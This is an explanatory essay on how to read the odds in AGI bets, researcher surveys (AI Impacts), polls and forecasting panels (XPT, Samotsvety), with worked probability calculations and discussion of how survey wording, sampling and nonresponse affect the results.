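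So the terms are very weak evidence of the lender's credence. Someone who thought AGI by 2030 was impossible and someone who gave it a 30% chance would both be lending at a loss, and either might do so to put the disagreement on record. The terms are weak evidence of Kokotajlo's credence too, because almost anyone would want a cheap loan. He later explained that he had made several such bets to prove he was serious, and that they had not been rational for him.

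Caplan argues that people who really expected doom would be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. Kokotajlo has done a little of this by putting off repaying his family's student loans and buying a car on the longest credit available, because he doesn't expect to have to pay all of it back. Caplan is right that few go further. But someone who gives doom by 2030 a 50% chance also sees a 50% chance of having to face the debts. Banks also lend against income, and Colbourn, who owns property but has no steady income, could not get a mortgage. People with middling credences and ordinary access to credit would be expected to borrow modestly.

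### Default and tied-up money

The sceptic also risks not being repaid. If the chance that the borrower defaults is *d*, the sceptic should expect only (1 − *d*) of the repayment, and the break-even probability falls to 1 − *K*/((1 − *d*)*R*). For the 2017 bet, which is due in 2030, a 10% chance of default lowers it from 35% to 28% at 2% interest, and a 20% chance lowers it to 19%. One commenter thought the most important question about the bet was whether both men, or their estates, would remember it and bother to settle. Under the terms, the money goes to Caplan's heirs if he dies, and if Yudkowsky dies, his main heir has to pay only after inheriting more than $200 from him.

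Sincere believers are also the most likely to default, because somebody who is sure the world will end has no reason to keep money for a repayment. If they do set aside the full repayment, they tie up twice what they received and gain nothing to spend. Another commenter suggested giving the borrower a year after the deadline to earn the money. That would help an honest borrower with a salary, but the lender would still have to trust the borrower to pay.

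Between strangers, this can rule out a bet altogether. One sceptic, who put the chance of AGI within seven years far below 0.1%, would not lend to a believer in another country, because nobody could force repayment and the loan would amount to a gift. Colbourn had the same problem in 2024, when he was looking for people to take the other side of a similar bet. He considered offering his house as security but heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. A third party could have held the money, but then he could not have used it. An automatic contract in cryptocurrency would have needed far more collateral than the debt, in case prices fell. He relied on his reputation instead, and one sceptic agreed to give him €10,000 up front in return for €20,000 plus inflation after the end of 2027. The sceptic worked out that the deal was worthwhile if at least 60% of the repayment arrived,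 and thought extinction so unlikely that nearly all the risk was that Colbourn would default.

Bettors can avoid default by depositing their stakes with a third party at the start. The website Long Bets works this way, with the winnings going to charity. But the bettors give up the return their money could have earned. Suppose two people each deposit $1,000 for ten years at even odds, when they could have earned 5% a year after inflation by investing it. The winner receives $2,000, but the investment would have grown to $1,629, so each bettor needs to be at least 81% sure of winning. If a believer gives AGI a 75% chance of arriving in that time and a sceptic gives it 25%, each is only 75% sure of winning. Despite their large disagreement, both should expect to do better by investing the money.

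A commenter made the same complaint about Barnett and Besiroglu's longer-dated offer, in which a believer would risk $3 to win $1 by 2030. The commenter objected that a 33% return over eight years was worse than an index fund. That comparison is fair only if the believer sets the $3 aside, and two people who trust each other can leave their money invested and settle at the end. Barnett and Besiroglu also offered to split the bet into a series of two-year contracts, because they recognised that a distant payoff gives people little incentive.

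### Deciding whether AGI has come

An extinction bet at least has an obvious outcome, but the two sides of an AGI bet need a way to decide, years later, whether AGI has been achieved, a question on which researchers already disagree.

Kokotajlo and his lender chose an arbiter, Ramana Kumar, to judge whether there is convincing evidence of an operational AGI. The lender supplied guidelines, including that the system should match any human in virtually all relevant domains, turn vague instructions into tasks and solve hard mathematical problems unlike any in its training data. The list is explicitly incomplete, and Kumar may change it as people learn more about intelligence. This allows for surprises that nobody could have written into a contract, but it also means both sides are betting partly on Kumar's opinion, much as forecasters in the 2022 tournament were predicting Nick Bostrom's.

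Even here the written terms are ambiguous. The bet is on whether there is "no AGI in 2030", but the guidelines set the date of judgment as 6/7/2030, which an American would read as 7 June and a European as 6 July. If AGI arrived in October 2030, Kokotajlo could argue that he had won because it was still 2030, and the lender could argue that he had not because the date of judgment had passed.

Some bettors let one of the parties judge the outcome. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agrees to pay $5,000 if, by the end of 2044, any of several dramatic economic changes has plausibly occurred "according to Bryan Caplan". One is a multiplication of world output, measured "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Karnofsky is relying on Caplan's honesty, which seems reasonable because Caplan's betting record is a large part of his public reputation. But few people could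 get a stranger to accept such a clause.

A written test reduces the role of judgment. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2022) responded to Elon Musk's claims about AI by offering a $100,000 bet under which AGI would have to pass at least three of five stated tests. But AI may pass the tests without being general. Barnett and Besiroglu's offer listed seven milestones, including a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many fields. Barnett later noted that random guessing scores 25%, so 80% would not show great competence. He had also taken other people's word that MATH, a second test made up of competition mathematics problems, was hard. When AI did unexpectedly well on it, he downloaded the problems, found them easier than he had thought, and moved his median date for AGI only a few years earlier.

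A highly capable AI could also fail such a test. Another of the seven milestones was a robot that unloads a dishwasher without breaking anything. The terms set an error rate below 1%, a time limit of 120% of the human average and even the blog post from which to take that average. One commenter objected that an AI could take over every country on Earth and still be unable to wash dishes.

Other bettors avoid the word AGI and bet on something that AGI should cause. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a bet on American economic growth. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others have staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real GDP per person is at least 15% above its highest level from a year or more earlier. The odds are 4 to 1, so the break-even probability is 20%.

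The parties tried to keep the growth figure from misleading them. They measure growth from the previous peak because a recovery can look like a boom. If output per person fell from 100 to 80 and then returned to 95 within a year, it would have grown by almost 19% from its low without any contribution from AI. They count only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems. If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, they wait for the government's third estimate. They also adjust the stakes for inflation, but no third party holds the money. They will choose an arbiter only if a dispute arises, when agreeing on one may be hardest.

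A growth bet also keeps *m* close to 1, because $100,000 would still matter in an economy that had grown by 15%. The bet's odds are therefore probably a better guide to the bettors' credences than those of a bet on AGI. But these are credences about growth rather than AGI. If AGI arrived in 2031 but companies took years to put it to use, Moll and Ho would win. They would also technically win if AI killed everyone in 2030, because there would be no more GDP figures.

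Proxies based on companies are more fragile. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) settle their disagreement by the revenue of three AI-related companies, including Nvidia's data-centre sales. Marcus gives himself about a 4% chance of losing, mostly because one of the companies might collapse through fraud or internal turmoil, so very little of that 4% is the probability of an AI market crash.

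A bet can use a forecasting website to decide the winner, but only if the website still exists when the bet is due. One proposed bet on superintelligence by the end of 2028 depended on a Metaculus question, and a critic pointed out that the site might close or reword the question. People might also recognise only in 2030 that a system from 2027 had qualified, and the believer would then lose despite having been right about the date.

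### "AGI 2027"

A forecast cannot be settled without an arbiter, test or proxy. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, published on 8 October, the investor Nathan Benaich (2026) reviews the year in AI and promises to grade the report's predictions later. Under the standard in State of AI Report (2026), each prediction should have a named event, a threshold and a deadline. One of the nine new forecasts, in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), reads in full "AGI 2027." The other eight at least describe an event, such as a US state passing a law that makes businesses accept cancellations from consumers' AI agents.

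Nobody could sensibly price a contract on those two words, because some researchers think AGI already exists under a loose definition, while others think it is decades away under a strict one. The deadline is also unclear. If the next report comes out in October again, Benaich will have to grade the forecast with almost three months of 2027 left.

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, rates Benaich's "AGI 2027" as the only one of the nine predictions that cannot be graded. Lee contrasts it with a 2025 forecast that AI agents would handle more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales and that spending on advertising through agents would reach $5 billion. People did start to shop through agents, but neither figure was established, so the report recorded a miss. Readers learned that the trend was real but still small. Lee also offers a defence of "AGI 2027". The choice of definition largely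 decides the answer, so leaving the definition blank may be more honest. That would be a good reason to give two or three dates under different definitions. Without any definition, Benaich has only postponed the argument over what counts as AGI until someone has to grade the prediction.

### If laboratories slow down

A bet can also go wrong because people act on the forecast. In 2023, someone willing to bet that AGI would arrive by 2030 asked for a clause cancelling the bet if the major laboratories deliberately slowed down. This person thought a slowdown unlikely but did not want a financial stake in avoiding one.

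A clause that cancels the bet if there is a slowdown changes the probability that the bettors are pricing. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a slowdown, and that AGI by the deadline has a 40% chance without one and a 10% chance with one. The overall chance of AGI by the deadline is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%, or 34%. With the clause, the fair price rises to 40%, because the bettors are then forecasting AGI on the condition that no slowdown happens.

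The clause is also difficult to write. Another person asked whether GPT-4 counted as a deliberate slowdown by a major laboratory, since OpenAI had finished the model in August 2022 and then spent months evaluating it before releasing it the following March. The person who had proposed the clause wasn't sure, because OpenAI had built the model quickly but released it slowly. A usable version would need to state how many laboratories must slow down, for how long and on whose evidence. It should also distinguish a decision to wait from a failure to make progress, since a company that had stalled might prefer to say it had chosen to wait.

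### Betting on nearer milestones

If AGI is close, AI should reach other milestones first, and believers can bet on those and collect while money still matters. This gives sceptics a good reply to the complaint that winnings will be worthless. For this reason, Barnett and Besiroglu set conditions for their offer that fell well short of AGI. They said they would be baffled if AGI were imminent while AI still could not solve mathematics word problems.

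Believers in near-term AGI objected to the odds. The essay that prompted the offer gave a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, but one version of the bet was at even odds. Someone can agree with the essay without giving the milestones a 50% chance. Barnett answered that the milestones were easier to reach than AGI, so their probabilities should be higher. He was right that they should be higher, but a 30% credence in AGI does not determine by how much, particularly for someone who expects software to advance much faster than robots and self-driving cars.

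Another suggestion is to bet on events that would make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on new data centres. A believer who expects to live longer if the moratorium passes would have more use for the winnings, and so would be more willing to bet. The price of the contract would then overstate the probability of a moratorium, for the same reason that the price of an AGI contract understates the probability of AGI. The bet also ties up money that the believer could have spent campaigning for the moratorium.

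Milestones are most useful when the two sides expect them at very different times. For example, Kokotajlo does not write code but has many ideas for machine-learning experiments, and over dinner he and Erdil discussed when AI assistants would let him carry out most of them without hiring engineers. Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within four years, and Erdil thought it probably would not happen within fifteen. They agreed that Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view if it happened within four years, and that otherwise Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's. They staked no money, so the value of money after the milestone did not affect the agreement.

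## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The respondents stake no money, so they don't have to consider what a dollar will be worth after AGI, and they lose no money if they answer carelessly.

### Who answered

The first two surveys went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two machine-learning conferences. In 2022, AI Impacts contacted a random half of the previous year's authors, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports 738 participants. The 2023 survey added three conferences and a journal, which brought in a wider range of specialties.

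For that survey, AI Impacts collected about 21,800 names from publications and found email addresses for 92% of them. Of these addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. In an earlier trial, people who were offered $50 replied much more often than people who weren't, so AI Impacts offered the money to everyone. The invitation described the subject only vaguely, to avoid attracting people with strong views on it.

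The December 2024 survey covered the same six venues. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, or 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. When they answered, the respondents had seen the first reasoning models but none of the agents that followed in 2025 and 2026. The results came out in September 2026.

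### What the questions say

Under the survey's definition, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They are also asked to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

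A different set of respondents answers a question about occupations. An occupation becomes fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labour" arrives when every occupation is fully automatable. This question also includes the jury exception and the instruction about feasibility, but not the assumption about scientific activity.

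Both definitions are strict and include physical work. A system that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs would count as AGI for Scott Alexander but would satisfy neither definition. Any machine that met the HLMI definition would also meet Alexander's, so a respondent's probability for his kind of AGI should be at least as high as for HLMI.

### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gives three points on a curve of probability over time. Half of the respondents give the number of years until HLMI has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing, and the other half give the chance that it will exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts then fits a gamma distribution to each person's three points. Gamma distributions are a family of curves that start at zero today and have two adjustable numbers, which together set where most of the probability lies and how long the tail is. The family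 includes the curve for a constant chance each year.

The next step is to average the curves. If *F*₁(*t*) is the first person's probability that HLMI exists within *t* years, and so on for *n* people, the combined forecast is:

*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

The headline date is the year in which *F* reaches 50%. Suppose there are only three respondents, who each expect a constant yearly chance but have medians of 10, 20 and 100 years:

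| Respondent's median | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 23 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 19% | 50% | 80% |
| 20 years | 10% | 29% | 55% |
| 100 years | 2% | 7% | 15% |
| Average | 10% | 29% | 50% |

The survey would report a 50% chance within 23 years. The average of the three medians is 43 years, because the third respondent's answer raises it. Averaging probabilities instead of years limits the influence of very late answers, which matters because some real respondents write "never" or "infinity". AI Impacts enters these as 100 million years and finds that the exact number makes no difference.

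The method gives people with short timelines a large influence on the early part of the curve. In the example, the first respondent supplies about 60% of the combined probability at three years. A minority who thought HLMI quite likely by 2027 could therefore have produced much of the 2023 survey's 10% figure for that year, so the figure does not show that a typical researcher gave it a 10% chance.

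In 2012, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used a different method. They asked four groups about their weaker version of HLMI and reported the median answer to each question. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a later posting of their results, gives a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of HLMI, and a mean of 2081. The median date for a 10% chance was 2022, which puts the odds against HLMI within ten years at 9 to 1. If the chance were the same every year, a 50% chance within 28 years would imply a 22% chance within ten, or odds of about 3.5 to 1 against. Part of the difference probably comes from using medians, since a few people who expect HLMI very soon can raise the average probability but hardly move the median.

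### The dates and the odds

| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | Years away | Estimated chance within ten years | Odds against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 14% | 6 to 1 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 17% | 5 to 1 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 25% | 3 to 1 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 32% | about 2 to 1 |

The headline results are dates, so the ten-year chances in the table are estimates that assume a constant chance each year. This assumption fits the early part of the 2022 survey's curve about as well as it fits the 2023 curve. For the 2022 survey, it gives a 12% chance by 2029, compared with the survey's own figure of 10%.

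Some accounts, including Portfolio's, give 2059 for the 2022 survey. AI Impacts originally published that date, then revised it to 2060 after small corrections to its code and data cleaning. The estimated ten-year chance is 17% with either date.

On the researchers' combined forecast, a $10 bet on HLMI within ten years would have needed winnings of $60 to break even on average if placed in 2016, but only about $21 if placed at the end of 2024. The 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 meant odds of 9 to 1 against, with a little over four years to run. These odds assume that nothing seriously disrupts science, so the odds on an ordinary bet should be somewhat longer.

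### Why the date moved after 2022

The 50% date for HLMI moved by one year between the surveys of 2016 and 2022. It then moved by 13 years in 14 months, and by another five years in the 14 months after that. ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and the first two versions of Anthropic's Claude all came out in the first of those 14-month periods, as did two widely signed open letters about the dangers of AI.

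The new models are the obvious explanation for the earlier HLMI date, but a change in the survey's sample could also explain it. AI Impacts expanded the survey from two venues to six, and from about 700 participants to 2,778. If researchers at the added venues had always expected HLMI sooner than those at the original two, the date would have moved without anyone changing their mind.

AI Impacts checked this by looking separately at the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. On the questions it compared, their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. The larger number of participants is not a good explanation either, because it makes the average less subject to chance but does not push it in any particular direction.

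A shift in respondents' nationality could have had a small effect. In 2023, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so even a 20-percentage-point rise in their share of the sample would have moved the average by only about two years.

Answers to some other questions hardly changed. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 5% in both 2022 and 2023. If the new venues had attracted people who were more excitable about AI in general, these numbers would probably have risen too. The stable medians are only modest evidence against this, because people tend to give round numbers, so the median can stay the same even when many individual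 answers change.

The surveys also asked about 32 narrower tasks in identical or nearly identical words. From 2022 to 2023, the forecasts moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and the average change was one year. The change for HLMI was much larger, at 13 years, but the tasks' dates had less room to move because respondents thought most of the tasks were less than ten years away. If a task was six years away in 2022 and its date then moved one year earlier, it would have been less than four years away by the next survey, a fall of more than a third. The wait for HLMI also fell by a little more than a third, from 38 years to 24.

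Many researchers most likely changed their minds after seeing the new models, but the surveys cannot prove this because AI Impacts did not follow the same individuals from one round to the next. Near-term forecasts changed less. The date for a 10% chance moved from 2029 to 2027, and the estimated odds against HLMI within ten years shortened from 5-to-1 to 3-to-1.

### Tasks or occupations

The gap between the dates for tasks and for occupations has narrowed since 2022, but it was still 56 years in the latest survey:

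| Survey | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In 2023, respondents gave full automation of labour a 10% chance by 2037, or odds of 9 to 1 against. Under the constant-chance rule, HLMI has about a 33% chance by the same year, or 2 to 1 against. In *AI Impacts Survey* (2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the result "a very large survey full of contradictions".

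AI Impacts has suggested several explanations for the gap. One is that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues undisrupted. With a median of 2047, the constant-chance rule gives HLMI a 93% chance by 2116. For the assumption to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to see about a 46% chance of a disruption that prevents full automation until at least 2116, which would lower the 93% to 50%. The 46% would be somewhat lower if the real curve has a longer tail than the rule assumes, but it would still be high.

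Question order is a more convincing explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimate when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an existing occupation they expect to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest case will probably give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract.

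AI Impacts also wonders whether people think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The occupations that respondents named as likely to be the last automated count against this. Computing and mathematics came first with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare, which does involve a lot of physical work, came third with 56. Respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when employers would actually replace people.

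It is hard to say which date deserves more trust. More people answered the HLMI question in 2023 (1,714 against 774), but a larger sample does not help if the wording leads people to overlook difficult tasks. The respondents who dated full automation had at least considered some specific jobs. Someone betting that machines will be able to do every job by 2037 should take seriously their 9 to 1 odds against it, even though people usually quote the HLMI date.

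*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* notes that the 2023 survey gave an earlier date than the 2016 survey for a 50% chance of full automation, but a later date for a 10% chance. Researchers as a group had become more confident that full automation would come eventually, but less inclined to expect it soon.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The wording of the HLMI question also affects the answer. In 2023, respondents asked to name a year for each probability put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040. Those asked to give a probability for each number of years put it 34 years away, in 2057. Assuming a constant chance each year, the first group's answer implies odds of about 2 to 1 against HLMI within ten years, and the second group's implies odds of more than 4 to 1. AI Impacts assigned people to the two versions at random, so the difference almost certainly comes from the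 wording.

One possible reason is that people shown a list of 10, 20 and 40 years infer that a wait of several decades is normal. AI Impacts does not know which version is more accurate and gives them equal weight. A survey that used only one version could therefore have reported a date about seven years earlier than 2047 or ten years later.

The 17-year difference between the versions is larger than the 13-year shift from 2022 to 2023, but it does not explain that shift, because each survey combined both versions in the same way. Even the more cautious half of the 2023 respondents, whose estimate was 34 years, expected HLMI sooner than the 2022 sample as a whole.

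Estimates of unlikely events can be even more sensitive to how the question is asked. In a related study, college graduates' estimates of the risk that AI would cause an existential catastrophe differed by a factor of nearly a million across question formats. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of rare events. The effect may be smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to working with numbers.

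### What the median leaves out

Critics also object to summarising the survey with a single year, as in "50% by 2047", because this omits the spread of the forecasts. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the answers, treating the questions about tasks and occupations as two ways of asking about the same event. On that basis, the researchers gave a 20% chance that it would be feasible to automate everything by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, leaving a 20% chance that it will happen later or never.

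The usual headline implies even odds on HLMI by 2047, while Adamczewski's summary implies odds of 4 to 1 against full automation by 2048 (20%). Including the occupation question explains only part of the gap. In the original curves, HLMI had a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation had at least 10%, so a simple average of the two would be at least 30%. The way Adamczewski combined individual answers must have lowered the figure further.

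Adamczewski recommends quoting at least two points on the curve. In a single short statement, he would say that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. This range is a better guide to the long run than a median, but it doesn't help with a ten-year bet because it leaves out the 20% chance of an earlier date.

A single date also doesn't show how much the researchers disagree, which they seem to underestimate. Individual forecasts in the 2023 survey varied widely, but when asked how far their views on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot".

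### People who did not reply

In 2023, 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not take part, and in 2024 the figure was 90%. If people who find the subject exciting are more likely to reply, the results will be biased towards early dates. Sarma and colleagues warn that the surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

Nonresponse could have a large effect on the results. Suppose that the 15% who replied in 2023 gave HLMI a 25% chance of arriving within ten years, and that the other 85% would have given it 15%. The average for everyone surveyed would then be 16.5%, and the odds against would lengthen from 3 to 1 to about 5 to 1.

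Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her co-authors reply that a 15% response rate is ordinary. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but response rates tend to be lower for larger mailings, and a survey sent to more than 20,000 people should get about 10%. A survey of life scientists got 15.7%. These comparisons show that AI Impacts did not do a bad job of recruiting, but a sample can be biased even when the response rate is normal.

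Their stronger argument is that they checked for bias directly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, and the checks found nothing that would change the results much. The $50 payment should also have brought in some people with little interest in the subject. But the checks cannot rule out a difference of opinion within each group between those who responded and those who didn't, since nobody knows what the latter think about HLMI.

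Another gap in the sample may bias the results in the opposite direction. According to Portfolio, the 2024 survey team thinks its sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the six venues. If those researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, perhaps because they have used unreleased models, the survey's dates are too late.

Even a perfectly representative sample of AI researchers might forecast badly. Grace and her co-authors point out that the respondents, though experts in AI, have no special skill in forecasting. AI has since reached some of the surveyed milestones, notably in mathematics, long before the predicted dates.

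### Safety leaders and the October 2026 poll

Survey results can depend on who is asked. Müller and Bostrom put the same question to several groups. Among people who had attended conferences on AGI, the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2040, compared with 2050 for a group drawn from the 100 most-cited AI researchers. People who attend AGI conferences presumably tend to think AGI is close enough to be worth working on.

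Polls of people who work on AI safety, such as one of 59 leaders in the field in February 2026, have a stronger selection bias than surveys of machine-learning researchers. People who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to choose a career in AI safety, so such a poll would lean towards short timelines even if everyone replied. The leaders of a small field also read each other's work, so 59 similar answers are much weaker evidence than 59 independent ones. But these leaders have probably thought about the question for longer than most people who publish at machine-learning conferences.

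The Cybernews poll of October 2026 surveyed a broader but small group of 103 people, all of whom had written or contributed to papers on AI, including papers that had not been peer reviewed. Besides the 22.3% who said that AGI already exists, Playtech reports that 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. In total, 66% thought AGI was already here or expected it within five years. Only 3.9% thought it was impossible.

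The sample was only 103 people, so the 22.3% figure would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points even if Cybernews had picked them at random from all AI researchers. The way they were selected could add a further error of unknown size. About 44% were from Europe, 26% from Asia and 21% from North America, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

Some answers also suggest that participants read the questions loosely. Nearly 6% said that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human experts across many fields, already exists. 52.4% said that AGI still needs a fundamental breakthrough, and at least 18% of participants must have believed this while also thinking that AGI would arrive within five years or had already come. That is a possible view, but it means expecting a major discovery within five years.

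The two-thirds figure counts people who chose a date, so it cannot be converted into odds of 1 to 2 against AGI within five years. A person who chose "three to five years" might give that period a probability of 40% or 90%. AI Impacts asks each respondent for three points on their probability curve because a single date does not show how probable they think it is.

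## Forecasting panels and Metaculus

AI Impacts surveys people who know about AI but have no special forecasting record, and offers them each $50 regardless of their answers. Other organisers have recruited people who forecast well, or have rewarded accuracy with prizes or a public score. None of these forecasters stakes money on the date of AGI.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts over four months. The experts specialised in AI or in other possible sources of catastrophe, such as nuclear weapons. Everyone stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers used team competition and cash prizes, and hoped that the experts' knowledge and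 the superforecasters' skill would lead to agreement. The two groups mostly did not agree, and they disagreed most about AI, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

The tournament could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for long-range questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. A forecaster who expects the others to think carefully should do well by working out the right answer. But someone with good private reasons for an unusual view might score better by reporting the more common one.

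On whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, the median forecasts were:

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% |

For 2030, the superforecasters' median forecast is equivalent to odds of 99 to 1 against, and the AI experts' median to about 10 to 1 against, though only five AI experts answered. That question is still open, but both groups have already underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

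The superforecasters' probability passed 50% between 2050 and 2100, or in about 2077 if it rose steadily between those two years. Entering some of their other answers into a model built by the researcher Ajeya Cotra gives a similar date, about 2080. The model uses growth in computing power to estimate when AI will be as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra's own median estimate at the time was 2040.

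The tournament also asked when "advanced AI" would arrive, defined as a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose it, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046. The same superforecasters gave a later date for AGI, about 2077, when the forecast depended on Bostrom's opinion instead of these tests.

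A third definition of AGI led to a much later forecast. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters answered a survey that defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation by AI. Their median probability for AGI by 2070 was 13%, or nearly 7 to 1 against. A straight line through the Bostrom forecasts gives about 42% by the same year. Bostrom might well recognise an AGI before machines could replace all human labour, so the two figures need not conflict. Respondents may also have given the survey less thought, since it offered no reward for accuracy and involved no discussion.

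Some of the superforecasters' answers contradict each other. They gave a 3.8% chance that, by 2070, world output in some year would exceed 115% of its highest earlier level, but only a 3% chance that this would happen by 2100, even though anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Both numbers are medians from 78 people, so at least some of them must have made this mistake individually. Anyone could profit from a forecaster who traded at these prices by buying the 2100 contract from them at 3 cents and selling them the 2070 contract at 3.8 cents.

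Over months of argument, the spread of the superforecasters' answers to the Bostrom question shrank by 42%, while the spread among the five AI experts roughly tripled. Reciprocal scoring gave the superforecasters a reason to move towards each other, so their agreement is reassuring only if it also came from better arguments.

### Samotsvety

Samotsvety is a small forecasting group that chose its members mostly for their records on public forecasting sites. In September 2022, it published AGI forecasts from 11 members, who had their reputations to protect but no stake in the answer (Samotsvety, 2022). Their combined forecast was a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100.

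The definition of AGI was almost the same as in the survey after the tournament, so the two groups' forecasts are unusually easy to compare. Samotsvety put the odds against AGI by 2042 at about 2 to 1. The superforecasters put them at nearly 7 to 1, even with a deadline of 2070. The small difference in definition cannot explain this gap. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* guessed that Samotsvety's members had spent longer on the question and knew more about the technology. About five of the 11 had some expertise in AI, and most had at least read a long report on its dangers.

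Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. For example, forecasts of 10% and 50% correspond to odds in favour of 1/9 and 1. The square root of their product is 1/3, or a probability of 25%, while their ordinary average is 30%. The method gives extra weight to a confident "no", so it did not produce the group's short timelines.

In January 2023, eight members of Samotsvety made new forecasts at the request of Epoch, which researches trends in AI. Samotsvety (2023) gives their mean probabilities of AGI as 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, with a median date of 2041. The 2030 figure means odds of a little over 2 to 1 against. 80,000 Hours quotes it as about 28% instead of 31%. Individual forecasts for 2030 ranged from 20% to 40%, and members' median dates ranged from 2034 to 2060.

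The group's estimated chance of AGI by late 2042 rose from 32% to slightly over half, or from odds of about 2 to 1 against to roughly even. Its estimate for 2100 rose from 73% to 81%. The group described its earlier figures as "a bit lower", which is fair for 2100 but understates the change for 2042. Some of this change comes from a new definition. In 2023, AGI meant a system that could pass a demanding Turing test against a person who is more knowledgeable than 95% of the population and can consult experts. Such a system might exist well before AI transforms the economy. Members were told to follow the spirit of the definition, because judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become economically important.

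Samotsvety gives three reasons for the change. Members had spent more time considering the arguments, including whether they were mostly hearing from people who expect AGI soon. They had used the latest systems, seen what others were building with them, and learned that Microsoft was in talks to invest billions more in OpenAI. They also relied less on simple statistical rules and more on thinking through AI progress year by year.

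One of those rules is Laplace's law, which estimates the chance that something will happen for the first time from how long people have been trying. After *n* years without success, the chance of success in the next *k* years is *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1). Counting from 1956, when AI research got its name, about 67 years had passed without AGI, so the rule gives a chance of about 10% for the rest of the decade, a third of Samotsvety's figure. The calculation includes nothing else known about AI, such as the large recent growth in computing power and investment. It was therefore reasonable for the forecasters to move away from it, though their forecast then depends much more on their own judgment.

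The 31% also accounts for the possibility that China blockades or invades Taiwan. The group thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely without such a conflict, which would raise the figure to about 37% if they meant a relative increase. The higher number is the better starting point for a bet that excludes war.

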